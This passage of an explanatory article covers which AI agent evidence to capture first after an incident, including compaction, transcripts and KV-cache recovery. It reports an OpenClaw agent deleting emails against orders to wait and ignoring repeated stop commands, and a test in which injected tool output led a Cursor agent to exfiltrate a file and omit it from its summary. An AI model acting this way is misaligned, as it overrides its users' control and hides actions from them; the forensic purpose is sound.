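# Order of volatility for AI agent state: what to capture first after an incident

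## What is the order of volatility, and what state does an AI agent hold?

The order of volatility is a rule from digital forensics, the discipline that recovers evidence from computers. It ranks evidence by how soon it will disappear, so that investigators know what to collect first. For example, they copy a computer's memory before its disk, because the contents of memory are lost when the power goes off, while a file on disk can last for years.

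An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or deleting an email, and reading the results. When an agent causes harm, investigators need to find out what instructions it had, what it had read beforehand and what it did. Some of the evidence that could answer these questions lasts for seconds and some for years, and much of it is on machines that the agent's owner does not control.

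### The rule in RFC 3227

The usual reference is Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, better known by its number, RFC 3227. RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that develops internet standards, publishes its work, and this one has the status of a "best current practice". Its authors wrote it for system administrators dealing with a break-in. They had noticed that reinstalling a compromised machine was getting quicker all the time, while archiving the evidence on it remained hard work, which made the easy option more tempting. (People who run agents face much the same temptation, since restarting a misbehaving agent takes a moment.)

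Their advice is to work from the volatile towards the less volatile, and they illustrate it with seven levels:

1. the processor's registers and cache
2. main memory, along with the running system's tables of network routes, neighbouring machines and active programs
3. temporary file systems
4. the disk
5. relevant logs and monitoring data on other machines
6. the physical configuration and the layout of the network
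7. archival media, such as backup tapes

Brezinski and Killalea call this "an example order of volatility for a typical system", and they tell responders to obtain the relevant order for each system in the incident. Even for ordinary computers, the details are debatable. The 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* from NIST, the US standards institute, splits up the RFC's second level. It puts network connections first, then login sessions, then the contents of memory, because a connection can time out while the investigator is collecting other data. NIST also advises investigators to weigh volatility against the likely value of each source and the effort of collecting it.

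Several of the RFC's other rules are relevant to agents. The RFC advises investigators to collect evidence before analysing it, and to leave the machine running until collection is complete, since a shutdown may destroy much of the evidence and an attacker may have rigged the shutdown scripts. Investigators should change as little as possible, including file access times. They should also close off outside routes by which the data could change, but the RFC warns that disconnecting a machine can set off a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence once it detects that it is off the network.

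The rule against shutdown has exceptions. SWGDE, a working group that publishes guidance on digital evidence, advises pulling the power cable if destructive activity is under way. An agent halfway through deleting a mailbox is a clear example of such activity.

### One agent and one mailbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described such a case on X. She had been running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their accounts. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the set-up had worked for weeks in a test mailbox. In her real mailbox, Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she approved. It started deleting anyway. A screenshot republished by Willison (2026) shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it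 to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept issuing commands. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that she had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent and terminate it there.

Tracing an agent through this job shows where its state arises. The model cannot open a mailbox or recall what happened a minute ago by itself, so it depends on the harness, the software around it that builds each request, runs the tools and keeps the records. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenClaw works in a broadly similar way. The harness gathers the standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, some notes about the local machine and the user's message, and sends them to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a search for twenty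 emails. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text and sends all of it back. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of calls.

The assembled context is the exact text that reaches the model in one request, and it is the closest thing to a record of what information the agent had when it acted. Every pass through the cycle produces a new one. In Codex, each context normally begins with the entire previous one, so the latest copy would contain nearly everything that came before. However, a copy is hard to obtain. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server arranges the pieces and controls the system message, so the harness on the user's machine never has the complete text. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined an OpenClaw installation on a Linux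 virtual machine and found that OpenClaw does not store the assembled context persistently.

A model's context window is the limited span of text it can take into account when it produces its next output, and a real mailbox can fill it quickly. When a session grows too long, the harness performs compaction, replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary so that the rest fits. Yue wrote that her mailbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction to wait got lost in the process.

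That is plausible, but it is a diagnosis after the fact. Windows Central, in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, quoted a later reply in which Yue said she had already removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's instruction files, but thought she might have missed something. So a lost instruction, a leftover one, or both may have caused the deletions. To tell which, responders would need the text the model received just before and just after compaction, plus the instruction files as they stood at the time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design proposal for the infrastructure under agents, recommends a similar record of the source text and the summariser's version for every summary, so that responders can reconstruct what information was available to an agent.

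While a model runs, its accelerators (specialised chips) store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that the model need not recompute them. This is the key-value (KV) cache. It holds arrays of numbers, not the text itself, according to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, typically clears an idle cache within five to ten minutes and always within an hour of its last use. An extended setting keeps the cache for up to 24 hours, and OpenAI supports only that setting for GPT-5.5 and later models.

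The harness runs as a process on the host machine, and its memory can hold data that is never written to disk, such as queued messages or commands awaiting approval. In a case like Yue's, the queue would be well worth capturing because it might show whether her stop messages had reached the model.

An agent may also run commands and code in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds its working files. Those files may include a scratchpad, where the agent keeps notes, plans or partial results during a task. A command in Yue's screenshot mentions a "keep list" of emails to spare. If the agent had written that list to a file, the file would show which emails it meant to keep.

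The transcript, the saved record of a session's messages, tool calls and tool results, is more durable. Gruber and Hilgert rate it the richest single source in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's documentation describes it as an append-only file that also stores compaction summaries and that the harness uses to rebuild the model's context for later turns. Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcript does not capture all of the assembled context. OpenClaw does not preserve the full tool descriptions sent to the model, and the system prompt may be missing too.

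Other state outlives the session. Long-term memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. OpenClaw keeps it in plain text files, one of which goes straight into the system prompt. It can also index these files in a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. An OpenClaw installation also contains cached credentials, which are the tokens, keys and login sessions that the agent or its harness holds in memory or on disk. These help show which accounts the agent could reach.

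Outside services also have records. The model provider may have logged the requests, the mail service may have logged the deletions, and the messaging app has the conversation. Much of what the public knows about Yue's case comes from her posts and a picture of a chat, and none of it comes from the Mac mini's disk. NIST recommends looking for alternate sources when the primary source is unavailable, but warns that getting an internet provider's records typically takes a court order.

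### Four ways to lose evidence

Volatile data disappear for different reasons, and the reason determines what a responder can do about it. In *Factors Affecting Data Decay*, Fairbanks and Garfinkel (2012) borrowed the idea of a decay rate from nuclear physics but conceded that too many processes interact in a computer to quantify it yet. For agents, it helps to distinguish four reasons that data disappear.

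Data can be lost when the process or sandbox holding it ends. When the harness process exits, the operating system reclaims its memory. When a platform tears down a sandbox, the files inside are lost unless someone has copied them out. The data may be intact until that moment and then disappear all at once, so a responder can save it only by copying it beforehand.

A system can overwrite data it holds while it keeps running. A busy accelerator reuses its memory for the next request. On a disk, deleting a file usually marks its space as free, and the content stays recoverable until the system writes something else there. Fairbanks and Garfinkel therefore expect deleted data to decay much faster in memory than on a magnetic drive. Overwriting often destroys only part of the data, and the remaining fragments can still prove that a file once existed.

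Alteration in place is harder to spot and, for agents, probably the most dangerous. A responder can still open the file or database the next day, under the same name and in good order, but it no longer has the content that the agent read. A memory file may have gained a line, the owner may have edited an instruction file, or a vector store may have taken in new documents. The remedy is a snapshot, a copy of a machine, container or data store as it stood at one moment. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes an order of volatility specific to AI systems and argues that responders must take a snapshot at a known instant or lose the state altogether.

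Records can also be lost when their retention period ends and the system deletes them by rule. Responders can at least look up this deadline in advance. Gruber and Hilgert found a 24-hour limit on runtime logs written into OpenClaw's code.

### Power-off and the other triggers

The classic order is mostly based on what a computer loses when it powers down. NIST defines volatile data as data that a live system loses at power-down or with the passage of time. Power-down erases memory but not disk, and it does not divide an agent's state as neatly. The table uses an agent like Yue's as its example, with the harness on a home computer and the model on a provider's servers.

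| State | Does power-off at the host destroy it? | What else can destroy or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled context | Yes, for any copy in the harness's memory | The next request; compaction |
| KV cache | No, it is on the provider's hardware | Idle time; reuse of the memory |
| Harness process | Yes | A crash, restart or update |
| Sandbox | Depends on where and how it runs | Teardown at the end of a task |
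| Transcript | No | Deletion or tampering |
| Runtime logs | Sometimes, if the system clears temporary files at boot | The retention period |
| Long-term memory | No | The agent's next note; an edit by the owner |
| Cached credentials | Only those in memory | Expiry, renewal or revocation |
| Outside services' records | No | Each service's own retention period |

Investigators can easily activate some of these triggers by accident. Compaction depends on the length of the session, so asking a running agent to explain itself can trigger it by adding text. "Collect first and analyse later" therefore also means copying an agent's state before questioning it. Restarting an agent can also delete evidence. OpenClaw checks for expired logs when its logger first starts, so a log more than a day old may survive the shutdown but be deleted at the restart.

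Leaving the machine on, the RFC's default, also changes the evidence. That rule works best on a system that changes slowly when nobody touches it. An agent left running keeps editing its notes and filling its context window, and in a case like Yue's it also keeps deleting the emails, which are evidence too.

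## Which orders of volatility have been proposed for AI systems?

RFC 3227 leaves responders to work out the right order for each system, and few people have yet done so for AI. Two documents from 2026 give a complete order. In June, AI Investigations, a project that publishes free resources for investigating AI incidents, set out seven steps in *First Hours* (2026) for people who have just learned that an agent has done something harmful. In August, Dehghantanha and Homayoun, researchers at the University of Guelph and Aalborg University, proposed nine levels in an academic paper.

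### Nine levels, from accelerator memory to training data

Dehghantanha and Homayoun kept the RFC's principle but replaced its levels. They argue that AI evidence comes from the stages of training and running a model, and that it decays at a very different rate at each stage. From most to least volatile, their levels are:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds the KV cache and the model's other intermediate calculations. New work can overwrite it within a request or between requests. They call recovery "largely aspirational" with current tools, since it usually requires monitoring that someone set up before the incident.
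2. The assembled context. Unless someone logs or intercepts it, it usually disappears with the request.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit. A responder can recover these only if a network capture or proxy was already running.
4. The host machine's memory, including the harness process. Ordinary memory forensics can copy it, but tools for interpreting AI software in such a copy are immature.
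5. Logs of requests and responses. These are usually easy to collect, and the main doubt is whether anyone had turned logging on.
6. Vector stores and the documents behind them. Responders can copy them, but the contents change as people add, remove or re-index documents.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, together with its long-term memory. These are recoverable if the harness keeps them, which is increasingly common but not guaranteed.
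8. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. They are stable, and whoever holds them can easily copy them.
9. The training data and the record of how the developer produced the model. This is the most stable level and often the most informative about tampering with the training, but it usually stays with the developer.

Accelerator memory and vector stores are placed in the list because they change, but logs and agent records are placed mostly because they may not exist. A log that nobody kept is not volatile, because there was never anything to lose, and a log that was kept may last for months. The middle of the list is therefore partly a ranking by availability, and it gives responders no deadlines.

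Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, no matter how informative the more durable evidence would be. This is stricter than NIST's advice to weigh volatility against value and effort. Taken literally, their rule means that a responder with access to the model's servers would start with accelerator memory, where collection is least likely to succeed. They describe the workflow built on this order as a "first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has yet evaluated it across real investigations.

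### Who can reach the evidence

What is "within reach" depends on the investigator's access, which the paper divides into three levels. An investigator with white-box access has the weights, the training data and the records of how the model was made, as its developer typically would. Grey-box access covers the logs, prompts, vector stores, tool-call records and configuration, but not the weights. It is typical of a company that deploys someone else's model, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it the most common position. An investigator with black-box access, such as an outside regulator, has only the inputs, outputs and externally visible behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that real access is often patchier than these levels suggest.

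An invented case illustrates the levels. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm copies its vector store and tool records, and finds that the retrieved document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The model provider traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the extra training material used to adapt a model. The regulator has little more than transcripts, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The provider can report its conclusion with high confidence, the firm with medium confidence and the regulator with low confidence.

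Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a "volatility reachability inversion", in which the most short-lived evidence is often available only to people who prepared to capture it, while the most durable evidence usually stays with the provider. They conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to reach.

This holds less well for an organisation that runs its own harness and rents the model. Model interfaces are stateless, as Slack's *Managing context in long run agentic applications* explains, so the harness has to resend the history with every request and can save a copy first. The second most volatile item on the list is therefore one of the easiest for this organisation to capture, except for anything the provider's server adds or rearranges, as OpenAI's does for Codex.

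Such an organisation cannot reach the accelerator memory at one end of the list or the weights and training data at the other, but it controls the systems that hold most of what lies between. If it also runs the model, it can reach more. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined three programs for running models on one's own computer and captured the machines' memory during live chats, because prompts may exist there without reaching the disk. An organisation that runs a downloadable model also has the weights, and may lack only the training data. Whether an organisation can reach a component depends on who operates it, and volatility is a poor guide to that.

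The part of the inversion about preparation is more robust. Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026), he warned that customers lack prompt logs and records of agents' decisions, and that evidence nobody collected before the incident does not exist. Whoever owns the harness can save each context, but somebody still has to turn on that saving.

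The claim about which evidence explains the most is weaker for agents. Training data matters a lot when someone has poisoned it, as in the invented case. But when an agent ignores an instruction or obeys a malicious web page, the text it had just read probably explains more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a proposed framework for reporting such incidents, lists user prompts, browser history and the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) as useful information. In Summer Yue's case, the context around the compaction was highly volatile, but most of it passed through her own Mac mini.

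### Seven steps for someone working alone

The AI Investigations playbook, numbered PB-001 and still at version 0.1, covers the first four hours after discovery. Its reader may be a single person at 3 am with no background in machine learning. After dealing with the immediate harm, the responder collects evidence in this order:

1. The live session, which dies with the process. The responder takes screenshots, copies everything in the terminal window and exports the session if the interface allows it.
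2. Process memory, which also dies with the process. AI Investigations advises people who don't already know how to copy it to move on.
3. The agent's local files, which last until someone "cleans up". They include session logs, configuration, long-term memory, vector stores and the agent's workspace, and the responder copies the whole directory.
4. The model provider's records, which may last 30 days or less. The responder asks the provider the same day to preserve them, naming the account and the period.
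5. Records at the services the agent used, such as a mailbox's trash and audit logs. Their lifetimes vary, and some are short.
6. Whatever the agent left in the world, such as posts, sent emails and published code. These may last forever or only until someone takes them down, so the responder archives them first.
7. The recollections of the operator and any witnesses, which decay within days. Each person writes an account separately, before discussing the incident and, if possible, before reading the agent's outputs.

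The stated lifetimes don't quite match the order. If recollections decay within days, they should come before provider records that last for weeks and posts that may last forever. Moving them up would add little delay, since a lone responder is often the main witness and can write a first account in a few minutes.

The screen of a live session shows only what the harness displays, which usually leaves out the system prompt and the tool descriptions. If the responder has frozen the process, as AI Investigations recommends where cutting off access is not enough, an interface that runs in the same process cannot export anything. Any fuller copy of the context may then exist only in process memory, so a responder who knows how to copy that memory should probably do it first.

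Outside the seven steps, AI Investigations tells responders to immediately record the exact model name, version and endpoint (the address that received the requests). Providers can update models without announcing it, and within weeks it may be impossible to tell which version was running.

AI Investigations based the playbook on the public record of real incidents and on established investigative practice, and calls it "not yet battle-tested". That record is thin, and according to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026), nobody has published a formal investigation of any incident in the project's case files. The cases can show which questions went unanswered, but not how much evidence a responder would have saved by following these steps.

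### Where the two orders differ

The table lists each kind of evidence with its place in the two orders.

| Evidence | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | AI Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache and other accelerator memory | 1 | Not ranked |
| Assembled context | 2 | 1, as far as the live session shows it |
| Network traffic in transit | 3 | Not ranked |
| Memory of the harness process | 4 | 2 |
| Logs of model requests | 5 | 3 if local, 4 if at the provider |
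| Vector stores | 6 | 3 |
| Transcripts and long-term memory | 7 | 3 |
| Sandbox | Not ranked | Only the workspace files, in 3 |
| Cached credentials | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| Outside services' records | Not ranked | 5 |
| Published posts, sent emails, code | Not ranked | 6 |
| Witnesses' recollections | Not ranked | 7 |
| Weights and training data | 8 and 9 | Not ranked |

The proposed orders differ mostly because they are written for different readers. AI Investigations leaves out accelerator memory and training data, which a lone responder usually cannot get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cover every kind of AI system, including ones that only produce text or scores, but leave out the outside services where an agent's actions take effect. That omission is serious in a case like Yue's, because the mail service's log may be the best independent record of which emails the agent deleted.

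Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank vector stores above agent records and long-term memory because the stores change as people edit the documents. But they also note, in discussing preservation, that an agent's memory accrues. An agent may add to its memory several times a day, while a company's policy documents may stay the same for a month. The two levels also overlap, since many agents keep their long-term memory in a vector store. Long-term memory shares a level with action records, even though an agent can rewrite its notes and a harness often only adds to a transcript. It would make more sense to rank long-term memory with the vector stores and put transcripts below both.

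These distinctions matter little to a lone responder, who can capture all of these items in one copy of the agent's directory. They matter more in a company where one team runs the vector store and another runs the harness. A company can also have one person contact the provider while another copies memory. AI Investigations designed its sequence for one person, so a team that followed it step by step would waste time.

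Neither order has a level for sandboxes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the memory of the agent's software but not the files in its container. AI Investigations lists the workspace with the local files, which works if the agent ran on the responder's own computer. If it ran in a rented container, the platform could delete the files while the responder was still taking screenshots.

Credentials are missing from both rankings too. AI Investigations asks for a list of the agent's accounts, tokens and permissions, but only after the evidence collection, by which time the responder should already have revoked the agent's access. A service's settings page may no longer show a revoked permission, so it would be safer to take a screenshot of the page before revoking access. Saul warned that in large organisations, the service accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create never appear in the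 inventories that response teams use, so those teams can't tell how far the damage could spread.

### Official guidance and other checklists

No official body appears to have published a ranking of agent evidence. At NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incident response, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discussed changes to the institute's general incident-response guide. NIST's *AI incident response sketching problem space* describes two planned lines of work, one on attacks on AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction. A case like Yue's would fall under malfunction.

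Industry groups have published more guidance, but no order of volatility. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists the evidence an investigator needs, including system and user prompts, model settings and records of calls to outside tools. The list also includes the model's raw outputs, because a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice. The framework recommends preserving the state of vector databases and copying evidence before containment. Copying first matters because the framework also suggests containing incidents in systems with memory by resetting the memory and purging conversation history, which would destroy some of the most useful evidence if it hadn't been copied.

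OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, takes a narrower view in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), which is written for security practitioners in general. For attacks on AI systems, the guide lists four sources of evidence: AI system logs, records of user interactions, application logs, and device and infrastructure logs. Someone must have set up all of these records in advance, and the list includes nothing that a responder would have to capture from a running agent.

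Several practitioners' checklists begin with the text the model received. ARMO, a security vendor, puts the prompt history first among six items to capture before containment. tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Runbook* (2026) starts with full prompt and response logs, to be frozen within 15 minutes. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents* allows 30 minutes and also starts with the conversation log, on the grounds that context windows and short-lived logs soon disappear. The two full orders also put the context near the top, but a saved log is much more durable than a live context. These checklists seem to rank evidence by usefulness, and a responder who exports a saved log first may lose a sandbox that was about to shut down.

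Available software also concentrates on durable data. AgentDFIR, a free forensic tool, collects the transcripts and configuration files that Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and other agents leave on disk. Its documentation gives no order of volatility.

### Lifetimes depend on settings

Agent evidence often has no typical lifetime, which makes it hard to rank in a fixed order. For example, Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the KV cache as the most volatile evidence, but a provider may clear it after a few idle minutes or keep it for a day. *TripleKV* (2026) describes a system that spreads agents' caches across accelerator memory, the server's ordinary memory and disk. In its experiments, a session with 50 agents generated 200 to 500 GiB of context, while the researchers had set aside only 64 GiB of ordinary memory for the cache. Cache data on disk could easily outlast the harness process that sent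 the request.

Even data left in accelerator memory can outlast a request. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of ways to protect agents' data, describes a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals that let one user of a shared chip read cache contents from another user's earlier session. It also notes that a conversation can be reconstructed word for word from a KV cache. Responders can hardly rely on a security flaw, but the example shows that the most volatile data is not always gone by the time they respond.

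Ordinary settings can change the order of the rest of the list. If an organisation logs every request in full, the assembled context is saved in a file and kept for a set period. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days and an agent writes to its vector store every few minutes, the vector store is more urgent to capture than the logs, although the nine-level order ranks the logs as more urgent.

Investigators in ordinary digital forensics have also had trouble agreeing on one list. *D2WFP* (2023), a protocol for investigating dark-web browsing, uses ten levels for Windows computers and says that no hierarchy is generally accepted. Like NIST, it splits up the RFC's second level, and it puts main memory sixth, after the routing and process tables.

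The published orders are therefore more useful as checklists than as sequences to follow. Saul recommends that organisations map each component of an AI system to its sources of evidence and their retention policies before an incident. Sorting those sources by how long their evidence lasts would produce an order for that deployment. For an OpenClaw installation, the order would include the 24-hour limit on runtime logs, which neither published order mentions.

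## How much of the context window can be recovered afterwards?

If the harness was set to log every request before sending it, investigators can recover nearly all of the context window's text. Otherwise, they have to piece it together from the transcript, the host machine's memory and the provider's records. How much they can recover then depends a lot on whether the model ran on the agent's own machine or at a provider.

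### How a harness assembles a request

A typical harness and model server prepare each request in six steps:

1. The harness loads the system prompt and the agent's instruction files. In OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert found that these files hold the agent's persona, a profile of the user, tool definitions and selected memories.
2. It adds descriptions of the available tools. Many of these come from outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness asks each MCP server what it offers, and the server replies with the name of each tool, a description and the inputs it accepts.
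3. It adds the conversation so far, often after shortening or dropping old tool results to save space.
4. It may search the agent's long-term memory or a document store and insert the passages that match best.
5. It adds the newest message or tool result and sends everything to the model server.
6. The server fits the pieces into a template that marks where each message begins and ends, and may add instructions of its own. It then splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. (These have nothing to do with access tokens.)

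A transcript usually covers the conversation in steps 3 and 5 and much less of the rest. The missing tool descriptions can be important evidence. *With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) lists "tool poisoning" among the threats that investigators may have to prove. In such an attack, a server misrepresents what its tool does, so the main evidence is the description it sent. According to the paper, the set of tools can also depend on the user's settings and workspace, or be fetched fresh from a third party's server. Reinstalling the same agent a week later may therefore produce different descriptions.

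The transcript can also contain more than the model received. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the harness trims old tool results only in the copy it sends to the model, and the transcript keeps them in full. An investigator could find a warning in an old tool result and wrongly conclude that the warning was still in the model's context when the agent acted.

The template in step 6 adds a smaller difference. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* found that LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, can display a live log of the exact formatted prompt, which may differ from the text in the saved chat. The log is lost unless the user redirects it to a file.

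Investigators can approximate a past OpenClaw context by combining the transcript with the instruction files, if those files haven't changed since. The approximation is enough for many questions, but not for settling whether a particular sentence was in the context at a particular moment.

### What compaction removes

An invented example shows how much text compaction can remove. An agent whose model has a 200,000-token context window is tidying a company's shared drive. At 180,000 tokens, the harness compacts the session, keeping the latest messages word for word and replacing everything older with a summary.

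| Part of the context | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Older messages and tool results | 150,000 | 0 |
| Summary of the older part | 0 | 3,000 |
| Latest messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 180,000 | 33,000 |

The summary is a fiftieth as long as the text it replaces. Most of the lost text is probably unimportant file listings. But suppose the user's first message also told the agent to leave the legal team's folders alone. That sentence is perhaps 15 tokens out of 150,000. If the summary omits it, the next request won't contain it, and the agent will continue as if the user had never written it. Summer Yue believed that her instruction to wait was lost this way.

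Whether investigators can still find the original messages once they have been summarized depends on the product. OpenClaw only adds to its transcript, so the older messages stay on disk alongside the summary. An investigator can compare the two to see what the summary left out. The summary's position in the file shows when the model lost the omitted material.

Codex is harder to investigate. According to Bolin, Codex asks OpenAI's server to compact the session, and the server returns an encrypted item that replaces the earlier conversation. An investigator who has every earlier message from a transcript still can't read the item that replaced them, so it may be impossible to tell whether an instruction survived compaction.

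Some models can compact their own context while they are still writing. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a method in which the model divides its output into blocks and summarises each one. The server then removes the original block from the KV cache. The harness is not involved. The server could still log the blocks, since they are ordinary output, but a log of only the final answers would omit both the text and the moment when the model lost access to it.

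### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Gruber and Hilgert found this reasoning in OpenClaw's transcripts and point out that traditional software leaves nothing comparable. This reasoning can be the only direct sign that an agent noticed something and acted on it.

Satter and colleagues tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a weather service that behaved normally for three requests. On the fourth, the service added hidden instructions to the forecast, telling the agent to read a file in the user's workspace and send the contents back inside another weather request. When the attack worked, the model acknowledged the instructions in its reasoning, made the extra request, and then summarised the weather for the user without mentioning any of this. Cursor had collapsed the reasoning on the screen, so a user would have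 had to open it to notice.

For many commercial models, however, the provider does not release the full reasoning. Bolin explains that OpenAI sends Codex the model's reasoning in encrypted form. Codex returns the encrypted block with its next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it so the model can continue its earlier reasoning. Codex receives at most a readable summary, which, like a summary of a conversation, can leave out the sentence an investigator needs. Copying the host's memory doesn't recover the full reasoning, because it was never on the host in readable form.

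The encrypted blocks are still worth saving. Some customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep the content of their requests. Bolin writes that for these customers, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. The customer's files may therefore hold the only copy of the reasoning, and only OpenAI may be able to decrypt it. It's unclear whether OpenAI would agree to do so for an investigation.

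A self-hosted model outputs its reasoning as ordinary text, and the harness can save all of it. However, the reasoning a model writes before acting is not always what caused the action.

### What is in the KV cache

At each attention layer, a model computes two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, for every token it processes. When it produces a later token, it compares that token's "query" with the stored keys to decide how much weight to give each value. The KV cache holds these keys and values.

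The size of the cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, the cache stores a key and a value in every head of every layer, where heads are parallel units within a layer. *MEMENTO* lists the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes 147,456 bytes, or 144 KB, so a context of 100,000 tokens fills almost 15 GB. The same context saved as plain English text would take about 400 KB, tens of thousands of times less than the cache.

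Saving the text is usually as good as saving the cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) shows that the cache contains only values derived from the text, and that a server can recompute what it needs without the cache and produce the same output tokens. An investigator who has the exact text and the model's weights therefore loses nothing when the cache disappears. The cache is the most volatile item in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's order, but it's only worth pursuing if nobody saved the text.

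### How long the cache lasts

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the KV cache from prompt caching. A model needs the KV cache for the whole context while it writes a reply. With prompt caching, the service keeps that cache after the reply and reuses it if another request begins with the same text. The documented lifetimes of a few minutes to a day apply to this retained cache.

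Without prompt caching, the data remains only until the server needs the space, and accelerator memory is scarce. Any remaining data is also hard to interpret. One common design stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens scattered across memory, and a table records which blocks belong to which request. Someone who copied the whole cache would also need this table to tell one user's conversation from another's. *KVGuard* (2026) points out that existing tools for checking accelerator memory don't track blocks or requests and treat the entire cache as one valid region. Once any request has written to a block, these tools no longer report it as uninitialised, even if a later request reads the old data by mistake.

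A responder who already suspects what a request contained could, in principle, check whether it is still in the cache by timing the server's reply. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, measured this delay on a local server. With Qwen3.5-9B, the first token came after 47 milliseconds when the opening text was in the cache and after 1,150 milliseconds when it wasn't. The test can only confirm a guess about how a request began, and it's only reliable once because it puts the guessed text into the cache.

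### Recovering text from accelerator memory

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) turned KV caches back into text, but they started with caches they already had. They tested three methods on models with one to eight billion parameters, using real chat messages. The most useful method recovers the text one token at a time. It runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model and compares the results with the captured cache, which can come from any single layer. The right token usually matches far more closely than the wrong ones, which is how the method identifies it.

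A tuned version of this method recovered the text almost perfectly when it used the same weights as the original model. When the target was a fine-tuned model and Luo and colleagues had only the public model it came from, similarity to the original text dropped to 0.89 for the first layer and 0.26 for a middle layer, on a scale where 1 is a match. With a different model's weights, similarity was below 0.1, no better than guessing.

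Another method is to have the model repeat the contents of its cache. Luo and colleagues loaded a captured cache, added an instruction to repeat the previous content and got back text with an average similarity of 0.58 to the original. Ibrahim and colleagues did something similar with llama.cpp, which many programs use to run models locally and which can save and restore a conversation's state. They restored conversations that contained a secret and asked the model to continue. Two models output the secret in all 50 attempts, a third in 25 and a fourth in only one. A model's failure to repeat something is therefore poor evidence that it wasn't in the cache.

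Getting the data off an accelerator is a separate problem. The best-known demonstration used the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, which Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) traces to local memory, a small, fast working area, on some Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination chips. The accompanying paper, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), explains how an attacker could use this to follow someone else's chat. The attacker first identified the model from leaked pieces of its weights, then repeatedly captured the inputs to its last layer and computed each word of the reply from them. The recovered text had mistakes but was easy to understand.

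This doesn't help responders much, because the listening program had to be running during the chat and it picked up the model's replies rather than the context behind them. Forensic tools for accelerators were also at an early stage. Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024) wrote that no research at the time focused even on malware hidden in graphics memory. None of these experiments recovered a context from an accelerator that had since been used for other work, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun's description of recovery as "largely aspirational" still seems fair.

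Recovery is more likely when the server has moved the cache to ordinary memory or disk. Luo and colleagues note that services almost always leave such caches unencrypted for speed. An organisation that runs its own model server should look there before trying the accelerator.

### Models that keep a running state

Some newer models, including the large Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super, replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a block of numbers that stays the same size however long the conversation gets. Each new token updates the block, which mixes the contributions of many tokens. The token-by-token method therefore has no separate entries to match there.

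Fu and colleagues tested what such a state still reveals by training classifiers on conversations with known contents, then applying them to small, noisy samples of the state from new conversations. The classifiers predicted private facts better than chance, even after the conversation had moved on to harmless topics. An investigator could use this method to answer a yes-or-no question chosen in advance, with some probability of error, but couldn't use it to recover quotations.

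The same research suggests that a saved request may not be enough. Deleting a fact from the visible prompt doesn't remove its contribution to a state that the server keeps using. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues moved the recurrent state from one conversation to another without changing the KV cache, and this changed how strongly the model favoured one answer over another. If a service carries such a state from one request to the next, investigators also need the earlier requests, because the latest one may not contain everything that influenced the model.

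### Host memory when the model runs locally

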